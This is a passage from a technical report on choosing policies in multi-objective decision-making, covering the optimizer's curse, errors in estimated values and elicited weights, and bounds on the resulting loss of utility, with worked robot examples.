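| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

Errors in the estimated values lose the most utility when the differences between the policies are about as large as the errors. When the differences are much smaller, the wrong policy is often chosen but little utility is lost, and when they are much larger, the wrong policy is rarely chosen.

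Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true values also vary. If the true values have standard deviation s and the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation e, the best-looking of K candidates is overstated on average by

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. With s = 1 and four candidates, the overstatement is 0.73 when e is 1 and 0.23 when e is 0.5. Halving e takes four times as much data, but it cuts the overstatement by more than half.

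Hu and Tang tested their model on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. When they picked each round's winner using 16 questions, its advantage over the average candidate on questions not used for selection was only 1% to 51% of the advantage measured during selection. Hu and Tang's model predicted this share closely across nine settings.

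The optimizer's curse weakens when the errors in the options' values are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each equally likely to be overvalued or undervalued by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the option with the higher estimate is overvalued 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is overvalued only half the time, so there is no disappointment on average. Policies tested in the same simulator often share errors. Whether a shared error affects the choice depends on the utility function.

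### Shared and separate errors under three utilities

Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning method, estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimate among the actions that could follow it. Taking the highest estimate at every step tends to make its values too high. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this overestimation matters under linear, Chebyshev and threshold utilities.

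The researchers used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten policies on its Pareto front, only four of which can be best for a linear utility. The experiment involved no learning. They added errors to the ten true value vectors and recorded which policy then ranked highest. In every case, all ten policies were available and the utility was correct, so any loss came from errors in the listed values.

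Each form of utility had 1,000 sets of parameters, drawn at random. The weight on treasure ranged from 0.17 to 0.65 for the linear utility and from 0.01 to 0.99 for the Chebyshev utility. The threshold utility counted treasure only if the submarine met a time limit, which ranged from 0 to 20 steps. With these ranges, the correct choices were spread roughly evenly over the policies.

In the consistent condition, the researchers added the same amount, δ, to both objectives of every policy. In the inconsistent condition, they drew a separate error between 0 and δ for each objective of each policy. They tested both conditions with values of δ from 0 to 5, on a task whose richest treasure is worth 20. They counted wrong choices and measured the utility loss as a share of the loss from choosing the worst policy.

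Consistent overestimation never changed the choice of a user with linear utility. If every value vector is too high by the same vector d, the utility of each policy rises by w·d, so the ranking stays the same. The error can differ between objectives, as long as it is the same for every policy.

The wrong values did cause a loss under the Chebyshev utility. In the robot example, suppose a user puts a weight of 0.3 on speed and has an ideal point of (10, 10). C's penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3, for its lack of speed, and B's is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, for its lack of safety, so C is better. If every listed value is 2 too high, C's penalty falls by 0.3 × 2 to 2.4, but B's falls by 0.7 × 2 to 2.1. The system then selects B, and the user loses 0.5. B's penalty falls more because B is weak on safety, which has the larger weight.

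The threshold utility gave the worst results. Even a very small consistent error caused many wrong choices, and as δ grew almost every choice was wrong. The lost utility was also much greater than under the Chebyshev form. In one of the researchers' examples, the submarine had to be back within 13 steps, and a policy that collected treasure worth 18.5 took 14. An error of 2.5 lowered its listed time to 11.5 steps and moved it from eighth place to first, so the user would have got a policy that missed the deadline.

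Inconsistent errors were more disruptive than consistent ones for all three forms of utility. They average only half of δ, so Vamplew and colleagues advise comparing an inconsistent δ of 0.4 with a consistent δ of 0.2. The linear utility now produced wrong choices because the errors no longer cancelled, but it was still far more robust than the threshold utility. The Chebyshev utility led to more wrong choices than the linear one, though at larger δ it seemed to lose a slightly smaller share of utility.

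The researchers chose the size of the errors themselves, so the experiment measures how sensitive each utility is to them but not how large a real learning algorithm's errors would be. It does show that an operator who knows the values are "a bit high" also needs to know the form of the utility to tell whether this matters.

### Evaluating every policy afresh

The separate evaluation that Hayes and colleagues recommend replaces the listed values with averages from new episodes, which are complete runs of the task. It should include every policy. If the operator re-tested only the apparent winner, they would discover that A was overvalued, since its new average would be near 5 and B would move into first place. But they would miss an undervalued B, because A's new average would confirm its listed 5.2 and they would not re-test B. The evaluation should also come before the algorithm discards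 any policies based on its own estimates.

The number of episodes depends on how much results vary from one to the next. Suppose the robot's reward on each objective has a standard deviation of 2 across episodes. The average of n episodes then has a standard error of 2/√n. To get one average within 0.25 of the true value with 95% confidence, the operator needs

n = (1.96 × 2 / 0.25)² ≈ 246 episodes

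Estimating two objectives for each of three policies requires six averages. To have 95% confidence in all six at once, the operator can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.638. That takes 446 episodes per policy, or 1,338 in total. If the estimates for both objectives are within 0.25 of the true values, so is any weighted average of them, and the new list can serve every user with a linear utility. At equal weights B leads by 0.5, so errors below 0.25 cannot displace it.

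Choosing between policies with closer utilities takes far more data. At a weight of 0.52, B leads by 0.32, and protecting that lead from estimation error takes 1,088 episodes per policy. At 0.55, B leads by only 0.05, and protecting the lead takes about 44,500 episodes per policy. Since a wrong choice there would lose only 0.05 in utility, it makes more sense to set the accuracy by the loss the user can tolerate than to insist on finding the best policy. A longer list takes more episodes mainly because there are more policies to run. With 100 policies and an accuracy of 0.25, each policy needs about 860 episodes, or 86,000 in total.

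No number of episodes is enough for the robot's threshold utility. B's true safety is exactly at the threshold of 5, so its average over the episodes will fall below 5 about half the time. When it does, B's utility appears to be just under 5 instead of 11. If the other values are accurate, the system selects C, which is worth 5, and the user loses 6.

A little of the optimizer's curse remains after re-evaluation, because the system again picks the highest of several estimates. After 446 episodes per policy, the standard error is about 0.095, so with three policies the average overstatement is at most about 0.08. An operator who needs an unbiased forecast can run the selected policy on another batch of episodes. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still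 off by about 6 percentage points.

Reusing the same test cases is much riskier. In Hu and Tang's main study, the models were rewritten over many rounds and scored on the same questions each time. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points above. A learning algorithm can overstate its policies' values in the same way if it uses one fixed set of episodes both to decide which policies to keep and to calculate the values it lists for them.

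Correcting a forecast does not necessarily improve the choice. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the plain averages from all the data were the best guide to which option to pick. When the options were similar, cross-fitting, which selects an option on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, gave less biased forecasts. But if the budget is fixed, holding data back for the forecast leaves less for choosing an option.

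When running new episodes is impractical, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards a prior expectation, and move less reliable estimates proportionally further. Suppose the operator expects policies to be worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's estimate of 6 comes from a few episodes and has a standard error of 1, while B's estimate of 5.5 has a standard error of 0.25. The adjustment lowers A to 5.2 and B to 5.4, so B now ranks higher. If both estimates had been equally reliable, the adjustment would have reduced their distances from 5 by the same proportion, and A would have stayed ahead.

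Ben-Haim objects that the operator may have no good source for the prior. The operator could instead learn the correction from data, as *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) does for sets of genes used to classify cancers and predict survival. It trains regression models on an initial batch of solutions to predict how much their scores overstate performance, then repeats the search with adjusted scores.

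### When deployment differs from the tests

More episodes reduce random error, but they cannot correct for a test environment that differs from the place where the policy will run. Suppose the operator tests the robot on dry floors and then sends it out on wet ones. At equal weights, A's true utility falls from 5 to 3 and B's from 5.5 to 4, while the slow C stays at 5. B scores highest in the dry tests, and more dry episodes would only make the operator more confident in it, but on wet floors the user loses 1 by running B instead of C.

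A simulator built from data can have the same problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on the available data and the analyst uses separate data for selection and evaluation. The model predicts a result comparable to the true optimum, but the chosen option achieves nothing. Optimisation had selected an option for which there was little data and the model was badly wrong. If the robot's simulator were built from data with few examples of fast cornering, it might overrate A in the same way, and new episodes in that simulator would repeat the error.

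Teoh and colleagues point out that each environment may have its own Pareto front, so the best set of policies can change along with their values. They tested existing multi-objective algorithms on tasks with varying starting states and dynamics, and found that the algorithms generalised poorly. When the form of a user's utility is known, they propose looking for policies with the highest expected utility across the environments the agent is likely to meet.

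The robot's operator could do this by testing on both kinds of floor and weighting the results by how often each occurs. If a fraction p of trips are on wet floors, B is worth 5.5 − 1.5p on average and C is worth 5. B is better only if fewer than a third of trips are on wet floors, and the operator has to learn p from the place where the robot will work.

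## How an error in the weights becomes a loss in utility

The robot's user can get the wrong policy even when every policy is on the list and every value is exact, because the system chooses with estimated weights. For a user with a linear utility, the loss depends on both the difference between the true weights w and the elicited weights ŵ and the shape of the Pareto front, so a small error may lead the system to select a clearly worse policy even though a large one may cause no loss.

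### The loss as the gap above a tangent

Let V(w) be the highest utility that any policy gives a user with weights w:

V(w) = max{ w·v(π) : π ∈ Π }

V is convex because it is the maximum of linear functions, one for each policy. For the robot, V has three straight pieces, which belong to C, B and A and meet at the corner weights 5/11 and 5/9.

Suppose the system chooses with ŵ and selects π̂. The utility of this one policy, w·v(π̂), changes linearly with w. At ŵ it equals V, because π̂ is the best policy there. At all other weights it is at or below V, because V is the maximum over all policies. The selected policy's utility is therefore a tangent to V at ŵ, and the user's loss is the gap between V and that tangent at the true weights:

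loss = V(w) − w·v(π̂)

Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) derive this result in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* for robots that minimise a weighted sum of costs. Their curve of lowest cost is concave, so its tangents lie above it instead of below. They call the gap between the tangent and the curve "regret" and point out that it is exactly the error from approximating the curve by its tangent at the wrong weights.

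If the system estimates the robot user's weight on speed at 0.57, it selects A, and the tangent is the line 10a. At a true weight of 0.5, the tangent's height is 5 and V's is 5.5, so the user loses 0.5 units of utility.

Botros and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed estimate, the loss is a convex function of the true weights, since it is a convex function minus a linear one. As the truth moves away from the estimate in a given direction, the loss never falls, and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. The robot's losses show this pattern:

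| True weight on speed | Loss if A runs | Loss if B runs | Loss if C runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.00 |

### A bound from the size of the error

The operator doesn't know the true weights and so can't calculate the loss exactly, but may have some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. That is enough to bound the loss. The derivation is original to this report.

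Let v* be the value vector of the user's best policy. The system selected π̂ because, under the estimated weights, it scored at least as high as the best policy:

ŵ·v(π̂) ≥ ŵ·v*

The loss is w·(v* − v(π̂)). Adding ŵ·(v(π̂) − v*), which cannot be negative, gives

loss ≤ (w − ŵ)·(v* − v(π̂))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the length of w − ŵ times the length of v* − v(π̂). The loss is therefore at most the weight error multiplied by the distance between the value vectors of the best and the selected policy. The loss can be large only if at least one of these two factors is large.

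For the robot user with a true weight of 0.5, an estimate of 0.55 costs nothing, because it is below 5/9 and the system still selects B. An estimate of 0.57 selects A. The weight error is then (−0.07, 0.07), and B's value vector minus A's is (−4, 5), so the bound is

0.07 × 4 + 0.07 × 5 = 0.63

The actual loss is 0.5. The difference of 0.13 is the term added in the derivation, which is A's lead over B under the estimated weights (5.70 against 5.57). The bound is therefore exact when the estimate falls on a tie, and it gets looser as the system's preference for the wrong policy gets stronger. An estimate of 1 also selects A and also costs 0.5, but the bound rises to 4.5. (The simpler product of lengths gives 0.634 for the estimate of 0.57, hardly worse than 0.63, because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.)

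An operator who doesn't know which policy is truly best can bound the loss using the largest distance between any two policies on the front. A and C are the furthest apart, and confusing them loses at most 20 times the error in a, or 1.4 for an error of 0.07. A tighter bound holds here because B is best over a band about 0.10 wide between A and C, so an error of 0.07 can only confuse neighbouring policies. Confusing A with B loses at most 9 times the error, and confusing B with C at most 11 times, so the robot's user loses at most 0.77. Missing policies and wrong listed values would add to this loss.

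### Steps on a cornered front, a gentle rise on a curved one

If the true weight stays at 0.5 and only the estimate varies, the robot's loss is a step function. It is zero for estimates from 5/11 to 5/9 and 0.5 for all others.

Steps like these appear whenever the choice is among a limited number of policies. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) note in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that they can also appear when a robot can move anywhere in continuous space. A robot going around an obstacle may take the same tight detour for many different weights. Once the weight on a short path is high enough, the robot abruptly switches to the other side of the obstacle.

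*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) describes a real decision with the same structure as the robot's. A police department had to choose handgun ammunition that would stop an attacker but was unlikely to kill. Experts rated 80 bullets on both objectives, and only three could be best under a linear utility. On scales from 0 to 1, their values for stopping power and low severity of injury were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The middle bullet is best when the weight on stopping power is between 0.33 and 0.54. If the true weight is 0.4, an estimate of 0.5 loses no utility, but an estimate of 0.6 leads to choosing the bullet with the most stopping power, which loses 36% of the achievable utility.

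On a smoothly curved front there are no steps. Suppose a more flexible robot could run at any setting along a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so that speed² + safety² = 100. At a true weight of 0.5 the best setting is about (7.07, 7.07), which is worth 7.07. The table compares the loss on this front with the loss for the original three policies, calculated for this report:

| Estimated weight | Error | Loss with A, B and C | Loss on the quarter circle |
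|---|---|---|---|
| 0.535 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.07 |

On the curve, a small error in the weights causes a loss of about 14 times the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. This follows from the bound, which multiplies the error by the distance the selected value vector moves. On a smooth front, that distance is roughly proportional to the error when the error is small, so the bound grows with the square of the error. For small errors, the bound is about twice the true loss. For example, when the estimated weight is 0.57, the bound is 0.137 and the loss is 0.068.

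The curve loses less utility than the three-policy robot when the error in the weights is small, and more when the error is large. At this true weight, the three-policy robot cannot lose more than 0.5, because A and C are both worth 5. The curve can lose more because it has settings that are much better for this user than either extreme.

### The flat maximum

If we plot the utility a user receives against the weight estimate used to choose the policy, the curve peaks where the estimate is correct. When the front is smooth, the curve is level at its peak, so a small error in either direction reduces utility very little. Decision analysts call this the flat maximum.

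Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, argued that in any choice that involves a continuum, fairly large departures from the best response barely change the expected payoff. They were writing about psychology experiments that pay participants for accurate answers, where this flat maximum is a nuisance because a careless participant earns almost as much as a careful one. They wrote that researchers had rediscovered the effect "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

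The flat maximum effect helps someone choosing a policy, because a rough estimate of the weights may be enough. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) defended the effect on similar grounds, arguing that if several models perform about equally well, an organisation can pick the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

Some researchers in the 1970s went further and recommended giving every objective the same weight. McClelland cites the statistician Howard Wainer's claim that the choice of weights makes no difference, but explains why this doesn't apply to decisions like the robot's. The supporting theorems came from regression, which aims to predict scores for a whole population. If people with high test scores also tend to have high grades, almost any weighting of scores and grades ranks them in a similar order. On a Pareto front with two objectives,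 a policy that is better on one is always worse on the other, so which policy ranks higher depends on the weights. Stillwell and Edwards also found that removing dominated options makes a decision more sensitive to the weights.

McClelland calculated what equal weights would cost on fronts of the form xᵏ + yᵏ = 1. With k just above 1 the front is nearly a straight line, with k = 2 it is a quarter circle, and with k = 8 it bulges out almost to a square corner, where one option is close to the maximum on both objectives. The table applies McClelland's formula and gives the share of the best achievable utility that a user keeps when the system assumes equal weights:

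| True weights | Nearly straight (k = 1.1) | Quarter circle (k = 2) | Nearly square (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 88.7% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 71.0% | 89.4% | 98.2% |
| 1 and 0 | 53.3% | 70.7% | 91.7% |

On the nearly square front, an error in the weights causes little loss of utility because the same small region of the front is good for almost any weights. Utility falls more sharply with the error on the nearly straight front. With equal weights, all the options on that front have almost the same utility, so a slight preference for one objective moves the best option most of the way to that objective's end of the front.

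Ranking the objectives correctly by importance can avoid much of the loss. McClelland found that on the quarter circle, if the true weight on one objective is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the achievable utility. Reversing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 loses 40%. The same paper describes a choice among 24 cars that an automobile club had rated on 11 attributes. The car chosen using equal weights scored 59 points under the club's own weights, while the best car scored 68. Using weights based only on the attributes' order of importance led to the best car.

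Judging weights by how well they reproduce a user's ratings of the whole list can be misleading. On the quarter circle, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings of a user whose weights are 0.75 and 0.25, but they select an option with 89% of the best option's utility.

### Why distance between weights predicts loss poorly

A common measure of how well a system has learned a user's weights is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

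On the quarter-circle front, alignment is the right measure. The best value vector there points in the same direction as the weights, so the share of utility that the user keeps works out as w·ŵ divided by the lengths of w and ŵ, which is the alignment. This identity is a calculation made for this report, and it depends on the front being part of a circle. For the robot's three policies, alignment and loss have little to do with each other:

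| True weight | Estimate | Alignment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.832 | 0 |

The estimate with by far the worst alignment causes no loss in utility, because A is the best policy for every weight above 5/9. The estimate with the best alignment does cause a loss, because it and the true weight are on opposite sides of the weight at which two policies tie. On the robot task, the same policy is best across wide ranges of weights. If the true weight and the estimate were two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, they would still lead to the same policy 41% of the time.

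The measured error in the weights also depends on the units of the objectives. Suppose the operator scored safety out of 100 instead of 10. To describe the same user, the weight on safety must shrink to a tenth, and after rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the true weight on speed becomes 0.909 instead of 0.5. The estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.930. The error falls from 0.07 to 0.02 and alignment rises from 0.990 to 0.9997, but the system makes the same mistake and the user still loses 9% of the achievable utility.

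In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a simulated vehicle drives at constant speed along straight lines and arcs, and its user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. One estimate gives path length a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, so both have an alignment of 0.98. For one goal, the utility loss is 0.08 with the estimate of 0.4 and 0.52 with the estimate of 0.6. For a goal in a different place, the loss is 0.17 with the estimate of 0.4 and zero with the estimate of 0.6.

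They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. This is consistent with the bound derived above, which multiplies the weight error by the distance between two policies, because the theorem covers all possible tasks and that distance has no limit across them. For any one task with bounded values, a small enough weight error guarantees a small loss.

To see how often the problem arises outside constructed cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three tasks: the same kind of vehicle (three objectives), a car in traffic (four), and a robot arm serving drinks (eight). They drew 100 random weight vectors, treated each as a possible estimate of a user's true weights, and repeated this with 40 different draws. The correlation between alignment and the share of reward obtained averaged 0.41 for the vehicle and 0.45 for both the car and the arm. It varied widely between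 users and task instances, from −0.39 to 0.96 for the car. The estimates were random, not learned, so many were further from the true weights than a working system's would be, and the correlation among good estimates could differ.

An alternative is to measure the loss itself, either as a difference or as a share of the best achievable utility. The share does not depend on the units of utility, but it does depend on where zero is set on the scale, as does the ratio definition of an approximate Pareto set.

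A loss measured on one instance of a task also applies only to that instance. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that the share of reward an estimate obtained on one instance correlated only weakly with its share on another for the vehicle (0.44 on average) and the car (0.48), but more strongly for the drinks task (0.80). Accurate weights have an advantage here because exactly correct weights select the best policy in every instance.

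Calculating either alignment or loss requires the true weights, which researchers know only when they simulate the user. With real people, they can check how well the estimated weights predict a person's answers to new comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) used such a measure and acknowledged that it is useful mainly for comparing methods, because a prediction score doesn't translate into an amount of lost reward.

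The same difficulty arises for reward functions in general, which may not have a short list of weights to compare. *STARC*, a framework for measuring how different two reward functions are, rejects the ordinary distance between them. Doubling every reward, for instance, moves a reward function a long way without changing which policy is best. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing how a reward function and a person rank distributions of behaviour. In decision analysis, *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) likewise judges a choice by its utility as a share of the best achievable, in the worst case over all possible weights.

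### Experiments on learning the weights

If many weights lead to the same policy, a system that asks questions to learn the weights may waste some of its questions. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, tested this in simulation. Their system showed a user two paths at a time, asked which was better and updated its estimate of the weights. An existing method chose each pair of paths to learn as much as possible about the weights. The new method looked for two paths that could each still be the user's favourite, and where mistaking one for the other would be worst for the user.

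Each method used ten questions per run, with 200 runs on each task. The simulated users made mistakes, more often when the two paths were similar. The researchers measured the error in the weights, using alignment, and the relative loss from the path the system finally chose.

On a driving task with four weights, the existing method estimated the weights more accurately, but the two methods chose equally good paths. On a version of this task with more objectives, the existing method's median loss was still about 5% after ten questions, while the new method's was close to zero after eight. In the third task, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid, which made 19 weights. Both methods estimated these weights equally badly, but the new method found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while the existing method still had an average loss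 of about 15% after eight. The robot had at most 32 candidate paths for any trip, so a method could find the best one without estimating the weights accurately.

The new method's questions were also easier in the driving tasks. On the four-weight version, simulated users answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the existing method, because paths that differ greatly in cost are easier to tell apart. No real people took part, so the advantage depends on users making mistakes the way the simulation assumed.

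Wilde and colleagues then tested whether the weight error or the loss in the original situation better predicts the loss in a new one. They generated 40 users with 200 estimates each and moved the other car on the road to five new starting positions. The loss in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss in the original situation and 0.28 with the weight error. With the additional objectives, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the building, neither measure predicted the loss in new situations, since a trip through one part of the building reveals little about preferences for another.

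The 0.92 is a single correlation for the whole experiment, whereas the 0.48 that Wilde and Alonso-Mora later reported for the same driving simulator is an average of correlations calculated separately for each user and task instance. A single correlation can be high partly because some users are easier to satisfy than others, so the 2020 result is weaker evidence that a low loss on one task will carry over to the next for a particular user.

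Botros and colleagues used the tangent result to decide which policies to compute before asking any questions. Like optimistic linear support, their algorithm first optimizes each objective alone, then solves the task for the weights where the loss from using the solutions found so far could be largest. Evenly spaced weights are less efficient because many of them may produce nearly the same path, while too few cover a part of the front where the best path changes quickly.

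They compared the two approaches on a vehicle task with four objectives. Over ten rounds, a system asked simulated users, who never made mistakes, to choose between paths. To avoid favouring either approach, they drew the users' true weights from both kinds of set, 20 from each. The algorithm's sets led to smaller losses whether the system chose its questions at random or by maximum regret. With evenly spread weights, learning sometimes stopped improving because the set contained no path close to the user's best, and a larger set of that kind did not solve the problem.

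In an extended version of the work, *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues measured how much such sets leave out. On vehicle tasks with four objectives and randomly placed goals, the largest loss for any weights averaged 0.34 when the set had 20 evenly spread weights in addition to the four single-objective ones, and 0.05 when the algorithm chose the same number of weights.

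## A bound on the combined loss

An operator may face all three errors at once, with a good policy missing from the list, slightly wrong values for the others, and weights that are only an estimate. The user's loss still has a limit, which has one term for each error:

loss ≤ ε + 2δ + 2Lη

- ε is the coverage gap under the true utility u.
- δ is the largest difference between u and û on any offered policy, with both applied to the policy's true value vector.
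- η is the largest value-estimate error, so that no listed score of any offered policy is off by more than η on any objective.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of û in the largest-coordinate norm.

The bound, its proof and the robot calculations below are original to this report, though several of the pieces have relatives in published work.

### The proof

Let b be the offered policy that is best under the true utility, and let π̂ be the policy the system selects. The proof starts from the true utility of b and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the true utility of π̂.

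| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| u(v(b)) ≤ û(v(b)) + δ | u and û differ by at most δ on b |
| û(v(b)) ≤ û(v̂(b)) + Lη | b's listed scores are off by at most η, which changes û by at most Lη |
| û(v̂(b)) ≤ û(v̂(π̂)) | the system selected π̂ because its listed utility was the highest |
| û(v̂(π̂)) ≤ û(v(π̂)) + Lη | π̂'s listed scores are also off by at most η |
| û(v(π̂)) ≤ u(v(π̂)) + δ | u and û differ by at most δ on π̂ |

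Together, the five lines give u(v(b)) ≤ u(v(π̂)) + 2δ + 2Lη. The best possible policy has utility at most ε higher than that of b, so the combined loss is at most ε + 2δ + 2Lη.

Utility errors and value errors count twice because the system compares two policies, and either kind of error can make b look worse than it is and π̂ look better. The coverage gap, which is the distance between b and the best policy the user could have had, counts only once because a missing policy isn't part of that comparison.

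Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, make the same split for a system that learns a small set of basis policies and assigns each user to one of them. They prove that the average loss per round, measured against the best basis policy, shrinks as the system gains experience. The loss against the true optimum also includes the gap between that optimum and the best basis policy, which more experience with the same basis does not reduce.

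The factor of two also appears in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which studies a procedure that keeps the B candidates with the highest predicted utility in each round. If no prediction is off by more than e, the procedure loses at most 2Be per round. It loses nothing if 2e is smaller than every difference between a candidate it should keep and one it should drop. Similarly, the system here must select b if b beats every other offered policy by more than 2δ + 2Lη in true utility, and the user then loses only the coverage gap.

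Alegre and colleagues' bound for unfinished runs has a similar form. Suppose d is the distance from the user's weights to the nearest weights the system has trained for, r is the length of the largest one-step reward vector, and e is the most by which any trained policy falls short of the optimum at its own weights. Their combined policy then falls short of the user's optimum by at most

2(rd + e) / (1 − γ)

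The distance d counts twice because changing the weights can both raise the utility of the user's best policy and lower that of the trained one. The training shortfall e does not need the factor of two, because it is a gap to the best policy and not an error in comparing two policies. If the stored action values are exact, the argument above gives a bound of 2rd/(1 − γ) + e.

### No smaller bound holds in general

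Suppose the two offered policies have true utilities of 1 and 1 − 2δ, and û rates both at 1 − δ. The utility error is δ on each. If the system breaks the tie in favour of the worse policy, and learning missed a policy worth 1 + ε, the loss is

(1 + ε) − (1 − 2δ) = ε + 2δ

The example does not depend on an unlucky tie-break. If û rates the worse policy slightly higher, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to ε + 2δ. Errors in the listed values can add a further 2Lη. Suppose the worse policy's true utility is 1 − 2δ − 2Lη, and the listed values lower the better policy's elicited utility by Lη and raise the worse policy's by Lη. The two policies then tie again, and the loss is ε + 2δ + 2Lη.

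In the robot example, the loss can equal the bound even with linear utilities. Suppose the learned front contains only A and C, and the system estimates the weight on speed as 0.50 when it is really 0.46. A and C both have an elicited utility of 5, but their true utilities are 4.6 and 5.4, so δ is 0.4. The missing policy B has a true utility of 5.46, which is 0.06 more than C's, so the coverage gap is 0.06. If the system picks A, the user loses 0.86, which equals the bound of 0.06 + 2 × 0.4.

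### The bound on a typical mistake

The bound is usually looser than that. Suppose the offered set is still {A, C} with accurate values, but the true weight is 0.48 and the estimate is 0.52:

| Policy | True utility | Elicited utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| C | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| B (missing) | 5.48 | 5.52 |

The operator has a certificate that the coverage gap is at most 0.5 for every linear utility. The utility error is 0.4 on both offered policies, and the value error is zero, so the bound on the combined loss is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. The system selects A, and the user loses 0.68, partly from the missing policy and partly from the wrong weight.

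The difference of 0.62 has two sources. Of this, 0.22 arises because the certificate covers the worst weight, 0.5, while the gap at weight 0.48 is only 0.28. The other 0.40 is A's lead over C under the elicited utility, which the inequality in the third line of the proof leaves out.

The bound is uninformative in this case, because A is the worst of the three policies for this user and no choice could have lost more than 0.68. If each listed score might also be off by 0.25, the bound would rise to 1.8. The bound is informative only when the errors are small compared with the differences between policies.

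### Which utility the coverage gap refers to

The gap ε must hold for the true utility u, but the system can only check it under the estimate û. A set with no gap under û can still have a large gap under u, for example when the operator trains only for weights above 0.6 and the user's weight is 0.2.

The operator can use the gap under û if the utility error is at most δ on every possible policy, including those that learning never found. Call this gap ε′, and let v* be the value vector of the user's best policy. Then u(v*) is at most û(v*) + δ, and û(v*) is at most ε′ more than the best elicited utility in the offered set. The last four lines of the proof complete the argument, with b replaced by the offered policy whose true value vector û rates highest:

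loss ≤ ε′ + 2δ + 2Lη

For the robot with weights 0.48 and 0.52, the gap under û is 0.32. The utility error on B is only 0.04, so δ is still 0.4 and the bound is 1.12. This version has the advantage that the operator knows û, but δ is harder to establish because it must now cover the error in û on policies nobody has seen.

### A small average error is not enough

Developers often test a learned utility by its average error on a set of questions. But the bound uses the largest error on any offered policy, which can be much greater than the average.

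Suppose the true weight is 0.5, all three robot policies are available, and only 1% of the test questions involved A. Suppose also that û is exact on B and C but overestimates the utility of A by 1. The estimated utilities of A and B are then 6 and 5.5, so the system selects A and the user loses 0.5. The root-mean-square error of û on the test is only √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1, and using this as δ would suggest a loss of at most 0.2. In general, a root-mean-square error of e allows an error as large as e/√p on a policy that makes up a share p of the test.

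Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same problem in language models. A model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one that scores highest on a learned reward model, which serves as û. They measure the reward model's root-mean-square error e over the answers that the language model tends to write. Up to constants and a logarithm, their limit on the loss against a better answering policy is

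R·C/N + √N·e

R is the largest possible reward, and C is large if the better policy often gives answers that the language model rarely writes. The first term resembles a coverage gap and shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows with N. An answer with probability 1/N has a fair chance of appearing among N candidates, and the reward model can misjudge its reward by √N·e while keeping an average error of e. With e = 0.1 and N = 100, that error is 1.

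Huang and colleagues prove that this growth occurs on some problems. They also observed it on school mathematics questions, where accuracy first improved with more candidates and then declined. Their remedy penalises answers that the language model would rarely write, because the reward model's errors may be large on them. The modified method's guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With a uniform δ, adding a policy never increases the 2δ term, as long as û is also accurate to within δ on the new policy.

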